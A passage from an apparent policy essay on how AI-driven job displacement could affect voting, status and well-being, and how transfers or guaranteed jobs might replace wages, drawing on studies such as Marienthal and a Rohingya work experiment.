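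In presidential elections, counties with more exposure to imports shifted towards the Republicans. In congressional elections, Autor and colleagues found that exposed districts with a white majority, or with a Republican in office at the start, became more likely to elect a conservative Republican. Exposed districts where minorities formed the majority, or which Democrats already held, became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat, and moderates lost in both kinds of district. The shift had begun before 2016, so Donald Trump's candidacy cannot have started it. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

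Similar job losses moved voters in different directions, depending on who they were and which party they started with. So losing a job does not by itself make people right-wing, and any explanation has to include what the parties offered to different groups.

For robots, the main European study is Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*. It covers 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. Asking voters for their current occupation would not work, because robots may already have driven some of them out of the jobs they would otherwise have had. Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labour market as it was before automation. In simplified form:

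exposure = (sum over occupations of: chance of having that job × how easily machines can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country that year

People with higher exposure to automation were more likely to support the radical right. For example, a man's age and education might once have given him a 50% chance of a factory job with an automation score of 0.8 and a 50% chance of an office job with a score of 0.2. His vulnerability is the average, 0.5. His exposure is twice as high in a country that installs robots twice as fast.

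In an earlier working paper, Anelli and his co-authors examined why exposure to robots might affect how people vote. More exposed people saw their economic situation as worse, were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and were less confident that they could influence politics.

An American study by Frey, Berger and Chen, *Political Machinery* (2018), found more support for Trump in 2016 in local labour markets with more robots, even after accounting for trade and offshoring. By their estimate, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so almost anything that moved a small share of voters could have decided the result.

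These studies all measure marginal shifts in voting, so they do not imply that most displaced workers voted for the populist right. They also mainly cover factory workers, while AI threatens many office jobs.

### Why the populist right

The status explanation starts from the fact that a person's income and social rank can change independently. In *The Politics of Social Status* (2017), Gidron and Hall used surveys from 20 rich democracies and found that people who placed themselves lower in society were more likely to support populist right parties. The relative standing of men without a college education had fallen since 1987 in many of these countries. In *The Declining Middle* (2020), Kurer followed individuals over time in three democracies. He argues that a sense of losing ground to others draws workers in routine jobs to the right more than poverty does.

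A party can try to win voters who have lost status by promising to bring back the old jobs or to put people like them first again. Larger transfer payments would instead confirm that they have become dependent. On this view, voting against redistribution can make sense even for people who would receive the money.

One would then expect generous welfare states to have no less backlash, and *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) cites research by Jane Gingrich that seems to support this. In her 2019 study of automation and voting, welfare benefits did not appear to reduce the turn to the populist right much. Such comparisons are difficult because countries with generous benefits also differ in their party systems, levels of immigration and much else. Even if generous benefits do not reduce populist voting, cutting them may increase it, just as spending cuts lead to protest although spending increases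 do not seem to prevent it.

Piero Stanig, a political scientist and co-author of the European robot study, suspects that the decline of trade unions is also partly responsible for the turn to the right, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. In the past, unions usually told members to blame employers for layoffs and to vote for the left. When the robot study came out, Stanig and his colleagues were still collecting data to test this idea. Distrust could also play a part. People who think politicians have ignored them for years may not believe a promise of compensation, in which case they would reject redistribution even if they wanted the money.

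The robot study partially tests the status explanation. Anelli and colleagues found that the link between robots and votes remained after they adjusted for how threatened people felt in their status, as well as for nativism, traditional values and globalisation. If lost status fully explained the link, the adjustment should have removed it. But survey questions measure status threat only roughly, so the adjustment may have missed some of its effect. Lost status is probably one cause among several, and how much it contributes is unknown.

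The difference between these explanations matters for policy. According to Bocconi University, Italo Colantone, who co-wrote the robot study, points out that import competition ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that adopt robots tend to succeed and so produce wealth that a government could redistribute. If the problem is distrust or low income, that money could help a lot once people see it arrive, but it may do less if the problem is social rank.

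### What 8,234 people said about their work

Jacobs, of the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, set out to measure what people would lose besides pay. In June and July 2026, the pollster More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for him in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. The Indian respondents were recruited online and are much more urban and educated than India's population as a whole.

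Workers rated how important aspects of work such as pay, purpose, belonging and recognition were to them. Jacobs then sorted 6,224 of them into four profiles by what they valued most. Many gave their top rating to more than one aspect, so he chose the motive that was rarer among workers in general. The boundaries between profiles are therefore less clear than the labels suggest.

The survey then asked workers whether they would quit if they were guaranteed an income of 60% of their salary, and raised the offer in steps to 120%. Jacobs's model gives the lowest acceptable offer, T*, as

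T* = M + (N_work − N_out) / α

Here M is the salary, N_work is everything a person values about working apart from pay, N_out is what they would have instead if they left, and α converts well-being into money. A person who works only for the money and has nothing better to do would accept exactly M.

| Profile: values work mainly for | Share of classified workers | Refuse to quit even at 120% | Would look for paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
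|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic: purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Community: belonging, company | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status: recognition | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |
| Transactional: pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |

The last two columns come from a separate question about what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. Respondents could choose more than one activity. Among transactional workers, 79% chose some form of leisure, such as rest, hobbies or travel, and only 11% said they would look for another full-time job.

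Across all workers, 20% refused to quit even for 120% of their salary. The share was similar among people with low (21%), middle (18%) and high (22%) incomes, so attachment to work is evidently not limited to the well paid. It also does not seem to come mainly from expecting a raise, because workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, asked for the least to quit on average.

However, a slight majority would leave their jobs for 80% of their salary or less, and about three-quarters would leave for 100% or less. This seems at odds with the finding that 81% were satisfied with their jobs. By Jacobs's own formula, a person who gives up a fifth of their pay to leave must prefer life outside the job, even after counting the job's purpose and companionship. The differences between profiles were also modest. Intrinsic workers wanted between 2 and 6 percentage points more of their salary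 than transactional workers did, depending on how one treats the people who refused every offer.

Many of those who would quit did not plan to stop working altogether. Status-driven workers would quit for the lowest guaranteed income, a median of 70% of salary, and more than half of them would look for paid work or start a business. They seem to have seen the income as security while they tried for something better. But after Jacobs adjusted for age, country and other characteristics, they were hardly more likely to plan on paid work or a business than intrinsically motivated or community-minded workers.

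Quitting with a guaranteed income is also very different from being laid off. People who quit choose to leave, and nobody has told them that a machine does their job better. These answers may therefore be weak evidence of how displaced workers would feel on the same income. Some people may also have exaggerated their loyalty to their job, since they did not have to act on their answers.

The political results only partly fit the status explanation. Jacobs expected people who valued work for more than money to react more strongly to the threat from AI. But when he measured that threat by how likely people thought AI was to replace their own job, in all four profiles those who felt more threatened took a more favourable view of AI's effect on politics. The association was weakest among transactional workers. Some people who expected AI to take over their job apparently also expected it to create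 plenty of work in their industry.

He then measured the threat by whether people expected AI to harm jobs in their industry. With this measure, those who expected harm were more pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, and the link was somewhat stronger in the three profiles that valued work for more than pay. For each standard deviation of expected harm, pessimism rose by 0.41 standard deviations among transactional workers and by 0.48 to 0.54 among the others. Both answers came from the same set of questions about whether AI's effects would be good or bad, so a generally gloomy person would score high on both. The result also calls for caution because it depends on which measure is used.

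The survey's questions on voting intentions are its closest parallel to the older research on trade and robots, but the results differ. People who thought AI would replace their job were no more likely to favour a right-wing or populist party. Intrinsic and status-driven workers who expected AI to harm their industry were somewhat less likely to favour one. In the United Kingdom, where the survey included more political questions, people who expected such harm were more likely to believe that the system is rigged for the rich. Among intrinsic and transactional workers there, those who expected it also showed more support for redistribution.

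AI may push voters to the left, whereas robots pushed them to the right. Among white-collar workers, 40% expected AI to replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers, and in Britain those who expected this leaned more towards redistribution. But a simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that right-wing or populist parties, if the Republicans and India's BJP count as such, were already in power in two of the four countries, so voters who were angry with the government had a reason to avoid them.

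All these results are correlations from a single survey. Pessimistic people may both fear AI and distrust politics, and people in good jobs may say they value purpose because their jobs provide it. Few respondents can have lost a job to AI, so the answers reflect people's expectations rather than their reactions to job loss.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 US midterm elections, AI was a voting issue mainly because of data centres. Cameron reports that they became central to some state and local races, where they stood for broader worries about the cost of living. Supporting their expansion caused trouble for some candidates. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures involving data centres, and voters opposed development in 40 of them.

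The figure probably overstates how hostile the country is, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Many voters were also worried about electricity and water, which have little to do with jobs or status. Fear of losing work added to the opposition, but the votes on data centres cannot show by how much.

The midterms show that AI can cause a backlash long before it causes mass displacement. It is less clear whether the backlash slows the technology down. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, expected longer negotiations, higher costs and delays, but noted that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

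### Other ways to rank people

If people could no longer judge status by occupation, they would probably judge it by something else. They already use several measures. Jacobs uses the sociologist Lauren Valentino's term "heterarchy" for a society with competing ideas of prestige, in which a joiner may value practical skill more than a university degree.

Having many rankings makes high rank less scarce. If 100 people share a single ranking, only ten can be in the top ten. If they have ten independent rankings, about 65 people will be in the top ten of at least one (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). In reality, the same people often do well at several things, because health, talent, money and confidence help with most of them. A high rank also counts for little if nobody outside the group respects it, so the best chess player in a village may get less recognition than its doctor.

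Some replacements for a job would give status to anyone who meets a set standard, so they could in principle include everyone. The role of pensioner is the best tested, but it suits people who have had a working life and would be hard to offer to a 25-year-old who has never found a job. Caring for a family is another recognised role, and may be why women suffer less from unemployment than men. It is of little use to people who live alone, and Chan and colleagues point out that those who depend on a partner's income may find it harder to leave a bad relationship.

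Volunteering would appeal to many people who now work for a sense of purpose. It would do less for those who want recognition, unless others came to admire volunteers as they now admire successful professionals. Subsidised jobs might partly satisfy the norm that people should work, because participants would have somewhere to go and something to do. But Hetschko and colleagues doubt that such jobs fully restore identity while participants still depend on public support.

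Friends and clubs may not make unemployment much easier to bear. Research in the same review found that unemployment reduced life satisfaction just as much among people with many social ties as among people with few. This may be because most of their friends had jobs, so seeing those friends reminded them that they were out of work. If so, social ties might become more of a comfort as more people stop working.

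Wealth could also replace occupation as the main source of status. That would suit the owners of the machines, but people who all lived on the same transfer would share the bottom rank and have no obvious way to leave it. The economist Moses Shayo argues that people care about the standing of the groups they identify with as well as their own income. A nation is an easy group to turn to, because people born into it already belong and can't lose their place to a machine. Nationality would fail as a source of status for immigrants, and often for minorities. Many populist right parties already offer status based on nationality, and displaced workers may find that offer more attractive if nothing better replaces occupation.

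## Time, purpose and company without a job

A job determines much of a person's day, including when they get up, whom they talk to and what they are trying to get done. If people living on transfers can arrange all this for themselves, a society where most people no longer earn wages mainly has to provide them with an income. Otherwise, somebody will also have to organise something for them to do.

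### What unemployed people miss

Jahoda distinguished pay, the reason people take a job, from five other benefits of work, or latent functions: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, status and identity, regular activity, and a part in some collective purpose. She thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits. The psychologist David Fryer disagreed. In his view, unemployment does harm because it leaves people too poor to plan. Someone who does not know how they will pay next month's rent has little control over their future, however much free time they have.

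If Fryer is right, a secure and sufficient transfer would remove most of the harm. If Jahoda is right, much of it would remain.

In an Australian survey of unemployed people, described by Chan and colleagues, Creed and Macintyre tested the two explanations against each other. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of well-being. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The results give some support to both explanations. But the survey took place only once, and depression may itself make people worry more about money and find it harder to keep to a routine.

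European surveys may explain why social contact made no difference. They found that unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some see more of them. Unemployed people leave clubs and give up expensive outings largely because they are short of money. But the people they do see are often out of work too.

### The village that lost its factory

Jahoda's list grew out of a study of Marienthal that she helped run as a young psychologist. Marienthal, about twenty miles southeast of Vienna, depended on a single textile factory, which closed in the slump that began in 1929. By the autumn of 1931, three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment insurance, according to Migrant Knowledge (2020), and only one in five had a member with regular work.

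A team of ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village of Marienthal. They gained access to almost every family by handing out clothes, running gymnastics and needlework classes, and giving free medical advice (Oeser, 1939, *The Marienthal investigation*). They also asked villagers to record how they spent their days.

*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in German in 1933, described a community that had lost interest in nearly everything. It had been a stronghold of the Social Democrats, with a workers' library, many clubs and keen newspaper readers. Although people now had time to read, they borrowed fewer books. Christian Fleck, who wrote an introduction to a later edition, notes that the only organisations to grow were those that offered members a financial advantage, such as a cycling club that provided insurance.

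Near the end of their stay, the researchers noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so they hid with a stopwatch to measure the difference. Time seemed to matter less to the men, and 88 out of 100 did not carry a watch. The women still had households to run, so Jahoda and her colleagues considered them unpaid rather than unemployed.

Families were so poor that when a dog disappeared, its owner no longer reported it, presumably because someone had eaten it. Most households budgeted in detail, yet Oeser mentions a woman who suddenly bought curling tongs instead of food, and families who grew only flowers on their allotments. Children described their Christmas wishes as things they would like if they were able to wish.

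The researchers classified 69% of the families as resigned, 23% as unbroken, and 8% as desperate or apathetic. Attitudes varied with income. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month, adjusted for family size, while the desperate or apathetic families had between 19 and 25. This fits Fryer's view, although a family that has given up may also be less likely to find odd jobs.

Nearly everyone in Marienthal lost their work at the same time. British and German surveys suggest that unemployment hurts less when many others are also out of work, so the villagers may have felt less shame than if they had lost their jobs alone. Resignation still set in among people who could barely feed their children.

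### Apathy and stability

A 1938 review of more than 100 studies from the Depression concluded that unemployed people generally lost their confidence and sense of purpose and became apathetic rather than radical (cited in Kasy and Lehner, 2025, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*). The unemployed of Marienthal responded the same way. Fleck writes that many political activists and social scientists had expected the unemployed to rebel, and that Marxists had expected a revolution.

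Marienthal was stable only in the sense that it was free of violence, and Austria as a whole lacked even that. In March 1933, Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss began to govern without parliament, and in February 1934 his forces defeated a Social Democratic uprising. In Germany, the Nazis and Communists made large electoral gains during the same slump. A country can break down even when many of its unemployed are resigned, because others remain organised and angry.

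Apathy may even make a breakdown more likely. A society that settles conflicts by its own rules needs people who notice when a government breaks those rules and are willing to object. There are fewer such people in a village where residents have stopped reading newspapers and closed their debating clubs. Resignation is clearly a poor defence against dictatorship, though evidence from one village cannot show whether unemployment made it easier to impose one on Austria.

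Jahoda returned to Marienthal late in 1933 and found that the new regime was pressing unemployed people into what it called a voluntary labour service. She opposed almost everything the regime did, but she defended this scheme in a memo to Lazarsfeld because she thought only work of some kind could overcome their resignation. Her reaction suggests that an authoritarian government might win much support by giving idle people something to do.

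### Job loss and health

The Marienthal study is poor evidence of how unemployment affects physical health. Oeser reports that the villagers' health got much worse, while Beaumont, in a short 1934 abstract of the same study, says it improved. Modern research can follow far more people for much longer.

Danish researchers studied workers who lost their jobs when their workplace closed. Closures are useful to study because they affect everyone at a site, whereas a firm making ordinary layoffs may pick people who are already ill. Chan and colleagues report that mortality was 79% higher than expected in the year of the job loss and still 11% higher twenty years later. If two in every 1,000 workers would normally die in a year, a 79% increase would mean between three and four deaths. The risks of suicide and of death from alcohol-related disease, mental illness and traffic accidents all rose.

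Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty is unlikely to explain all of this. But money does help. In another study of closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference to the Europeans. Within the United States, unemployment raised the risk of suicide less in states with higher benefits.

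Joblessness may still damage health even if it becomes common and loses its stigma. Unemployed people tend to be less unhappy where many others are out of work, but the effect of job loss on mortality was larger in such places, perhaps because it took longer to find another job there.

Some harm from unemployment can last after people find work again. German researchers found that people remained less satisfied for at least five years after they returned to work. They used the same newer statistical methods as an American study that had questioned whether the harm lasts. The lasting harm may be greatest for people who were unemployed when young, which is worrying if AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring.

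### People who do not need the money

Lottery winners are the opposite case, because they gain an income without losing a job. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues reviewed, between 85% and 89% kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American studies. Even the winners who kept working in that American study had won $5.2 million on average. Many used the money to make their jobs more flexible. Some Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others reduced their hours.

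Lottery winners can keep both the prize and the job, which may explain why their choices seem to contradict Jacobs's survey. About three-quarters of the workers he surveyed would quit for a guaranteed income no higher than their salary, but they could have the money only if they quit. Winners may also have financial reasons to stay, since $400,000 replaces a salary of $50,000 for only eight years. Most importantly, their employers still want them. Their choices show that many people like having a job, but don't show how people would cope if nobody offered them one.

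Retirees come closer to a life without work, and most do well. In large American surveys, over 90% are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that well-being hardly changed for about 70%, fell and then recovered for 25%, and improved for 5%. It found no group with a permanent decline, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which leaves out many of the sickest.

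Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to stop working because of illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone. They are in worse mental and physical health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for income, earlier health and type of job. These adjustments are imperfect, and unhappy people may be more likely to remember their retirement as forced. Still, a similar pattern appears among mothers. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home.

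Retirement has drawbacks even for people who choose it. Comparisons between countries with different pension rules indicate that early retirement weakens memory and other mental abilities. Retirees' sense of purpose also declines a little on average, but it often grows among those who leave physically hard jobs with little freedom. Some of the people with the worst jobs may therefore benefit most from no longer working.

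How people spend their time seems to matter too. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied, and to have a stronger sense of purpose. The benefits appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two hours. They are greater when volunteers feel appreciated. Grandparents who occasionally look after their grandchildren tend to have better mental health, but raising them full-time can be a strain.

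Money is a weak substitute for such activities. The economist Betsey Stevenson distinguishes satisfaction from purpose in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual tasks. She points out that people in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones but less likely to feel that their lives have an important purpose. Religion seems to explain the difference in purpose. The Japanese government has asked people since 2024 how much *ikigai*, or purpose in life, they feel. Higher earners report only slightly more of it, while people who volunteer or take part in community life report much more.

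Selection bias affects all of these comparisons. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, and people who already have a sense of purpose may find it easier to join things. The effects of choice, activities and social norms are also hard to separate. A typical voluntary retiree chose to stop working, has a pension and friends in the same position, and lives in a society that thinks they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old whom no firm will hire may have none of these advantages, and nobody can say which they would miss most.

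### Work against cash in a refugee camp

An experiment can isolate the effect of work by paying some people to do a job and giving others the same money without the job. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people, about 780,000 of whom fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar in 2017. Bangladesh bars them from formal jobs, and 78% of the participants screened positive for depression.

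The experiment lasted eight weeks, and blocks of the camps were randomly assigned to one of three groups. In some blocks, participants got a job. On about three days a week, they made four rounds a day and recorded on picture sheets what 15 neighbours were doing, which took around two and a half hours in all. They earned an average of 450 taka ($5.30) a week, enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume. In other blocks, participants received the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute weekly survey. A control group answered the survey for 50 taka.

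The job raised an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 compared with the control group. The index combines standardised scores for depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and other measures. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers, while a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the Bangladesh camps had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also felt physically healthier and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. A wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the better test results.

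At the end of the study, the researchers offered the workers an unexpected extra week. Hussam and colleagues report in the published version that 66% were willing to give up cash payments to keep working for free.

The reason the job helped is less clear. To test whether structure mattered, the researchers gave a random subset of workers a calendar of their working days, but these workers felt no better than the rest. The job also led to hardly any more conversations than the cash did, and people who had been especially idle beforehand did not benefit more. However, people's sense of their value to their families did change. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they had the job and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

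These results probably overstate what a job would do for people in a rich country. The refugees had very little else to do, and the work was light, part-time and for a considerate employer. The experiment also lasted only two months. But it shows that, at least in some circumstances, people who receive enough money to change their lives still benefit far more from earning it.

### Jobs return to Marienthal

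Marienthal is now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of the municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, gardening, renovation and similar work for at least the collectively agreed minimum wage. One 60-year-old man, who had sent out more than 600 applications in three years, became an archivist of Marienthal's history.

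Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could measure its effects. They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the first had started work. Some of the questions measured Jahoda's five latent functions and financial strain, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

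| Benefit of work | Gain in the group that started first | Chance of at least this gain if the programme had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | 2.9% |
| Regular activity | 0.11 | 5.7% |
| Social contact | 0.09 | 12.3% |
| Collective purpose | 0.06 | 15.7% |
| Time structure | 0.05 | 17.3% |

The overall index rose by 0.11 and general well-being by 0.15, but there was no clear effect on depression or anxiety. The first group had spent only about half its days since October in a job, so the effect of actually working may be around twice as large.

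Unlike the refugee experiment, this one does not separate the effects of work from those of money. People in the first group had an average of 1,280 euros a month, compared with 888 euros for those still waiting. Relief from financial strain accounts for nearly a third of the gain in the index. The five latent functions alone rose by an average of 0.09, and the extra income may have contributed to some of that too. Only 43 people answered these questions.

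A year later, however, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the index than long-term unemployed people in similar towns, although only 30% of the people approached in those towns had replied. Over the whole programme, participants spent an average of 771 days in employment, compared with 216 in the other towns. Public spending per person was 28% higher, at 1,092 euros a month instead of 850. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the guaranteed jobs had pushed other people out of work.

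Recognition is the only latent function that stands out in both experiments and the Australian survey. Refugees felt more valuable to their families, and Austrians felt that others recognised what they did. Time structure mattered in Australia but had no clear effect in either experiment. If this pattern holds, people will need to do something that others value, not just fill their days.

### Should the state pay people to work?

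Korinek and Juelfs argue that enjoyment of work is not in itself a reason to subsidise it. With an unconditional income, people who like working could continue even if their labour had no market value. As machines produced more, the people with the lowest productivity and job satisfaction should stop first, because they would give up the least. Korinek and Juelfs would encourage work only if it benefits other people, through social ties or political stability, or if workers underestimate how much it benefits them.

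Suppose that a job would take away leisure a man values at 500 euros a month, that he would value its routine and company at 300 euros, and that his output would be worth nothing. Without a subsidy, he would stay at home. If his being at work is worth another 300 euros to his neighbours, the job's benefits total 600 euros, more than the value of the leisure he would lose, and a subsidy of just over 200 euros would persuade him to take it. But if singing in a choir would do his neighbours as much good and take up far less of his leisure, it would be better to support the choir. For this reason, Korinek and Juelfs expect society to find better substitutes for work in the long run, though they call this a conjecture. They also acknowledge that people may find it hard to agree on how large the wider benefits of work are.

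The refugees did not seem to underestimate the value of their job, since most of them would have given up money to keep it, but they had already done it for eight weeks. People who have been at home for a long time may not know how much they would value a job. That would justify letting them try one, but not making them stay in it.

There is much less evidence that subsidising jobs prevents unrest. Neither experiment reports effects on voting or protest. A jobs programme might make protest easier, because it would bring isolated people together and give them a workplace to organise in. That could be good for a society whose citizens have lost their leverage, but a government that subsidises jobs to prevent unrest might not welcome it.

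Korinek and Juelfs also overlook a practical problem. A person with a basic income is free to work for pleasure, but somebody else has to want the result. Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves but had not. There may therefore be a case for the state to create useful roles and match people to them, even if it doesn't pay them extra.

Guaranteed jobs have the strongest experimental support and may have lasting benefits. Chan and colleagues cite research on the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects in the 1930s. Taking part increased lifetime earnings by 4.6% and lengthened lives by about a year. But it would be much harder to guarantee jobs for a quarter of the workforce than for the 112 people who were eligible in Gramatneusiedl over the whole programme. Organisers would soon run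 out of tasks that obviously needed doing, especially if machines could do them better, and participants might get little recognition for work that everyone knew was unnecessary.

Volunteering and civic roles would be cheaper, and a few hours a week might be enough. Visiting lonely people or coaching a children's team also remains valuable when machines are more productive, because part of the value is that a person turned up. But those who most need a role may be the least likely to come forward. In Marienthal, villagers borrowed fewer library books after they lost their jobs, even though they had more time to read.

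Some people would need neither a job nor a substitute for one. Many retirees live well without either, and Stevenson notes that women whom society kept out of paid work found meaning in family and community life. But the same life can suit people badly if they did not choose it, as it did the mothers who wanted a job and could not have one. During the transition, a government could at least offer displaced workers a job they were free to refuse, as the Austrian programme did. No one who finished the training and was offered a job turned it down.

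## Replacing wages with transfers

Guaranteed jobs would probably reach only some displaced workers, and the rest would need an income that does not depend on work. Governments already pay transfers to relieve poverty, but a society without poverty can still be unstable, because people who have enough to eat also protest and vote governments out.

### What the payment has to do

A wage arrives every month, usually grows with the economy, and requires no proof of need. A transfer that replaces it has to offer something similar.

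The size of the transfer matters because people made financial commitments while they were earning. A laid-off accountant with a mortgage may lose her house on an income that a student would find comfortable. Unemployment insurance deals with this by paying a share of the former salary, but a graduate who has never had a job then gets little or nothing.

Recipients also have to know the money will keep coming. Fryer thought unemployment harmed people because they could no longer plan, and a payment parliament renegotiates every year would leave much of that harm in place. Since large spending cuts tend to lead to unrest, a modest payment the state can keep up may be safer than a generous one it later has to cut.

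Deciding who qualifies is hardest if the payment is only for people who lost work to AI. An official can check that a firm closed its call centre, but has no way to check whether a particular 23-year-old would have got a job there without AI. Any eligibility rule will exclude some people who lost as much as some of those who qualify.

The payment also has to grow. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed sum would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy. Linking it to prices would only partly solve the problem. Suppose a payment starts at 30% of average income and rises with prices, while average income grows by 7% a year after inflation. Recipients could still buy as much as before, but the payment would fall to about 15% of average income after ten years and below 8% after twenty.

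Finally, the money has to come from a source that does not shrink along with wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, note that labour taxes are governments' largest source of revenue. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a state can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε reflects how much taxable earnings shrink when the tax rate rises. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour gets 60% of income, and 18% when labour gets 20%. European Union countries now raise about a fifth of GDP from labour, so if labour's share fell to 20%, no tax rate on wages would raise as much as they collect today.

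### Keeping people's income, or their place

The amount the state would have to raise to replace wages depends on what it is trying to preserve. Suppose an economy has a total income of 100, everyone earns the same wage, and a very small group also owns all the capital. The labour share is 60%, so people without capital have 60% of the average income. AI then doubles total income to 200, while the labour share falls to 20%. Total wages fall from 60 to 40, and capital income rises from 40 to 160. The state taxes capital income and distributes the revenue equally.

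To bring people without capital back to 60, the tax has to raise 20, which is 12.5% of 160. To keep them at 60% of the average, it has to bring them up to 120, which means raising 80, or 50% of 160.

In general, if the labour share falls from s to s′ and total income grows by a factor of g, the necessary tax rates are

absolute income: (s/g − s′) / (1 − s′)

relative income: (s − s′) / (1 − s′)

Growth makes it cheaper to protect people from hardship, but it does nothing to lower the tax that would preserve their relative income. The same economy might pass through these stages:

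| Total income | Labour share | Tax that keeps absolute income | Tax that keeps relative income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 120 | 40% | 17% | 33% |
| 200 | 20% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 400 | 10% | 6% | 56% |

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, found the same pattern in a more detailed model, where a tax on workers whose skills are needed to build AI funds transfers to workers whom AI can replace. As AI improves, the tax needed to keep the replaceable workers' consumption at its old level first rises and then falls, while the tax needed to give them an equal share of the gains keeps rising. Either way, the early transition is difficult because wages are already falling and there is not yet much growth to share.

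In the example, everyone's income would double with a 50% tax. The owners would have 80 from their capital after tax, up from 40, so the rate is less confiscatory than it sounds. With a 12.5% tax, the owners would keep 140, and nobody else would gain anything from the growth.

So the lower tax prevents hardship but allows much relative deprivation. Whether that would cause unrest depends on whom people compare themselves with. Compared with their own past, they have lost nothing, and they may care little about a few distant billionaires. But someone who expected to share in the growth, or whose neighbour owns many shares, may well feel cheated.

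Because this example assumes equal wages, it leaves out the people who would be worst off. Someone with no wage would get only the transfer, which is 20 under the lower tax, a third of their old income. The tax would have to be 37.5% for the transfer alone to match their old income of 60. The example also ignores the schools and hospitals that wage taxes now help to fund, and it assumes that owners won't respond to the tax by hiding income, moving or investing less. Machines may also make many goods cheaper but not flats in popular cities, so the same income might buy more of some things and less housing.

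### When capital takes nearly everything

Growiec and colleagues used their framework to work out which policies would still reduce inequality after full automation. In it, cognitive work S, by people or AI, has to combine with physical capital K, which includes computers and robots:

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ)

The exponent θ is below zero, so output requires both K and S. With equal weights and θ at −1, capital gets half of all income when K and S are equally plentiful, and 90% when there is nine times as much S as K.

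Software is easy to copy, but somebody has to build each chip and robot. Once AI can do all cognitive tasks, physical capital therefore becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income approaches 100%. The shares going to human work and, eventually, to AI software approach zero, though the software's owners may do extremely well first.

For an economy with full automation, Growiec and colleagues reach these conclusions, assuming that the state pays out any revenue equally:

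| Policy | Ownership of capital | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including compute and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build compute and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI services | Unchanged | Unchanged in the long run |

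Under a permit scheme based on a proposal by Larsen and others, governments would cap the production of robots and compute (the hardware that runs AI), auction tradable permits to companies, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would have to pay before they built anything, which would make evasion harder.

Land cannot move abroad, so taxing it is attractive, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income. A consumption tax does not penalise investment, and Growiec and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Lockwood that gives it a leading role during the transition. But poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people, so the tax hits them harder unless the payments make up for it. The tax would also miss anything AI systems used for purposes other than human consumption.

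These conclusions follow from the assumption that pay roughly reflects what each input contributes. A company that controlled the only good AI model could charge far more than it costs to copy the software, and its profits might then stay large. In Jackson and Kanik's model of such a monopoly, the profits are at first too small to compensate the workers who lose out, so the state also has to tax the workers who gain. Later, a tax on the profits alone is enough.

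### A payment or a share

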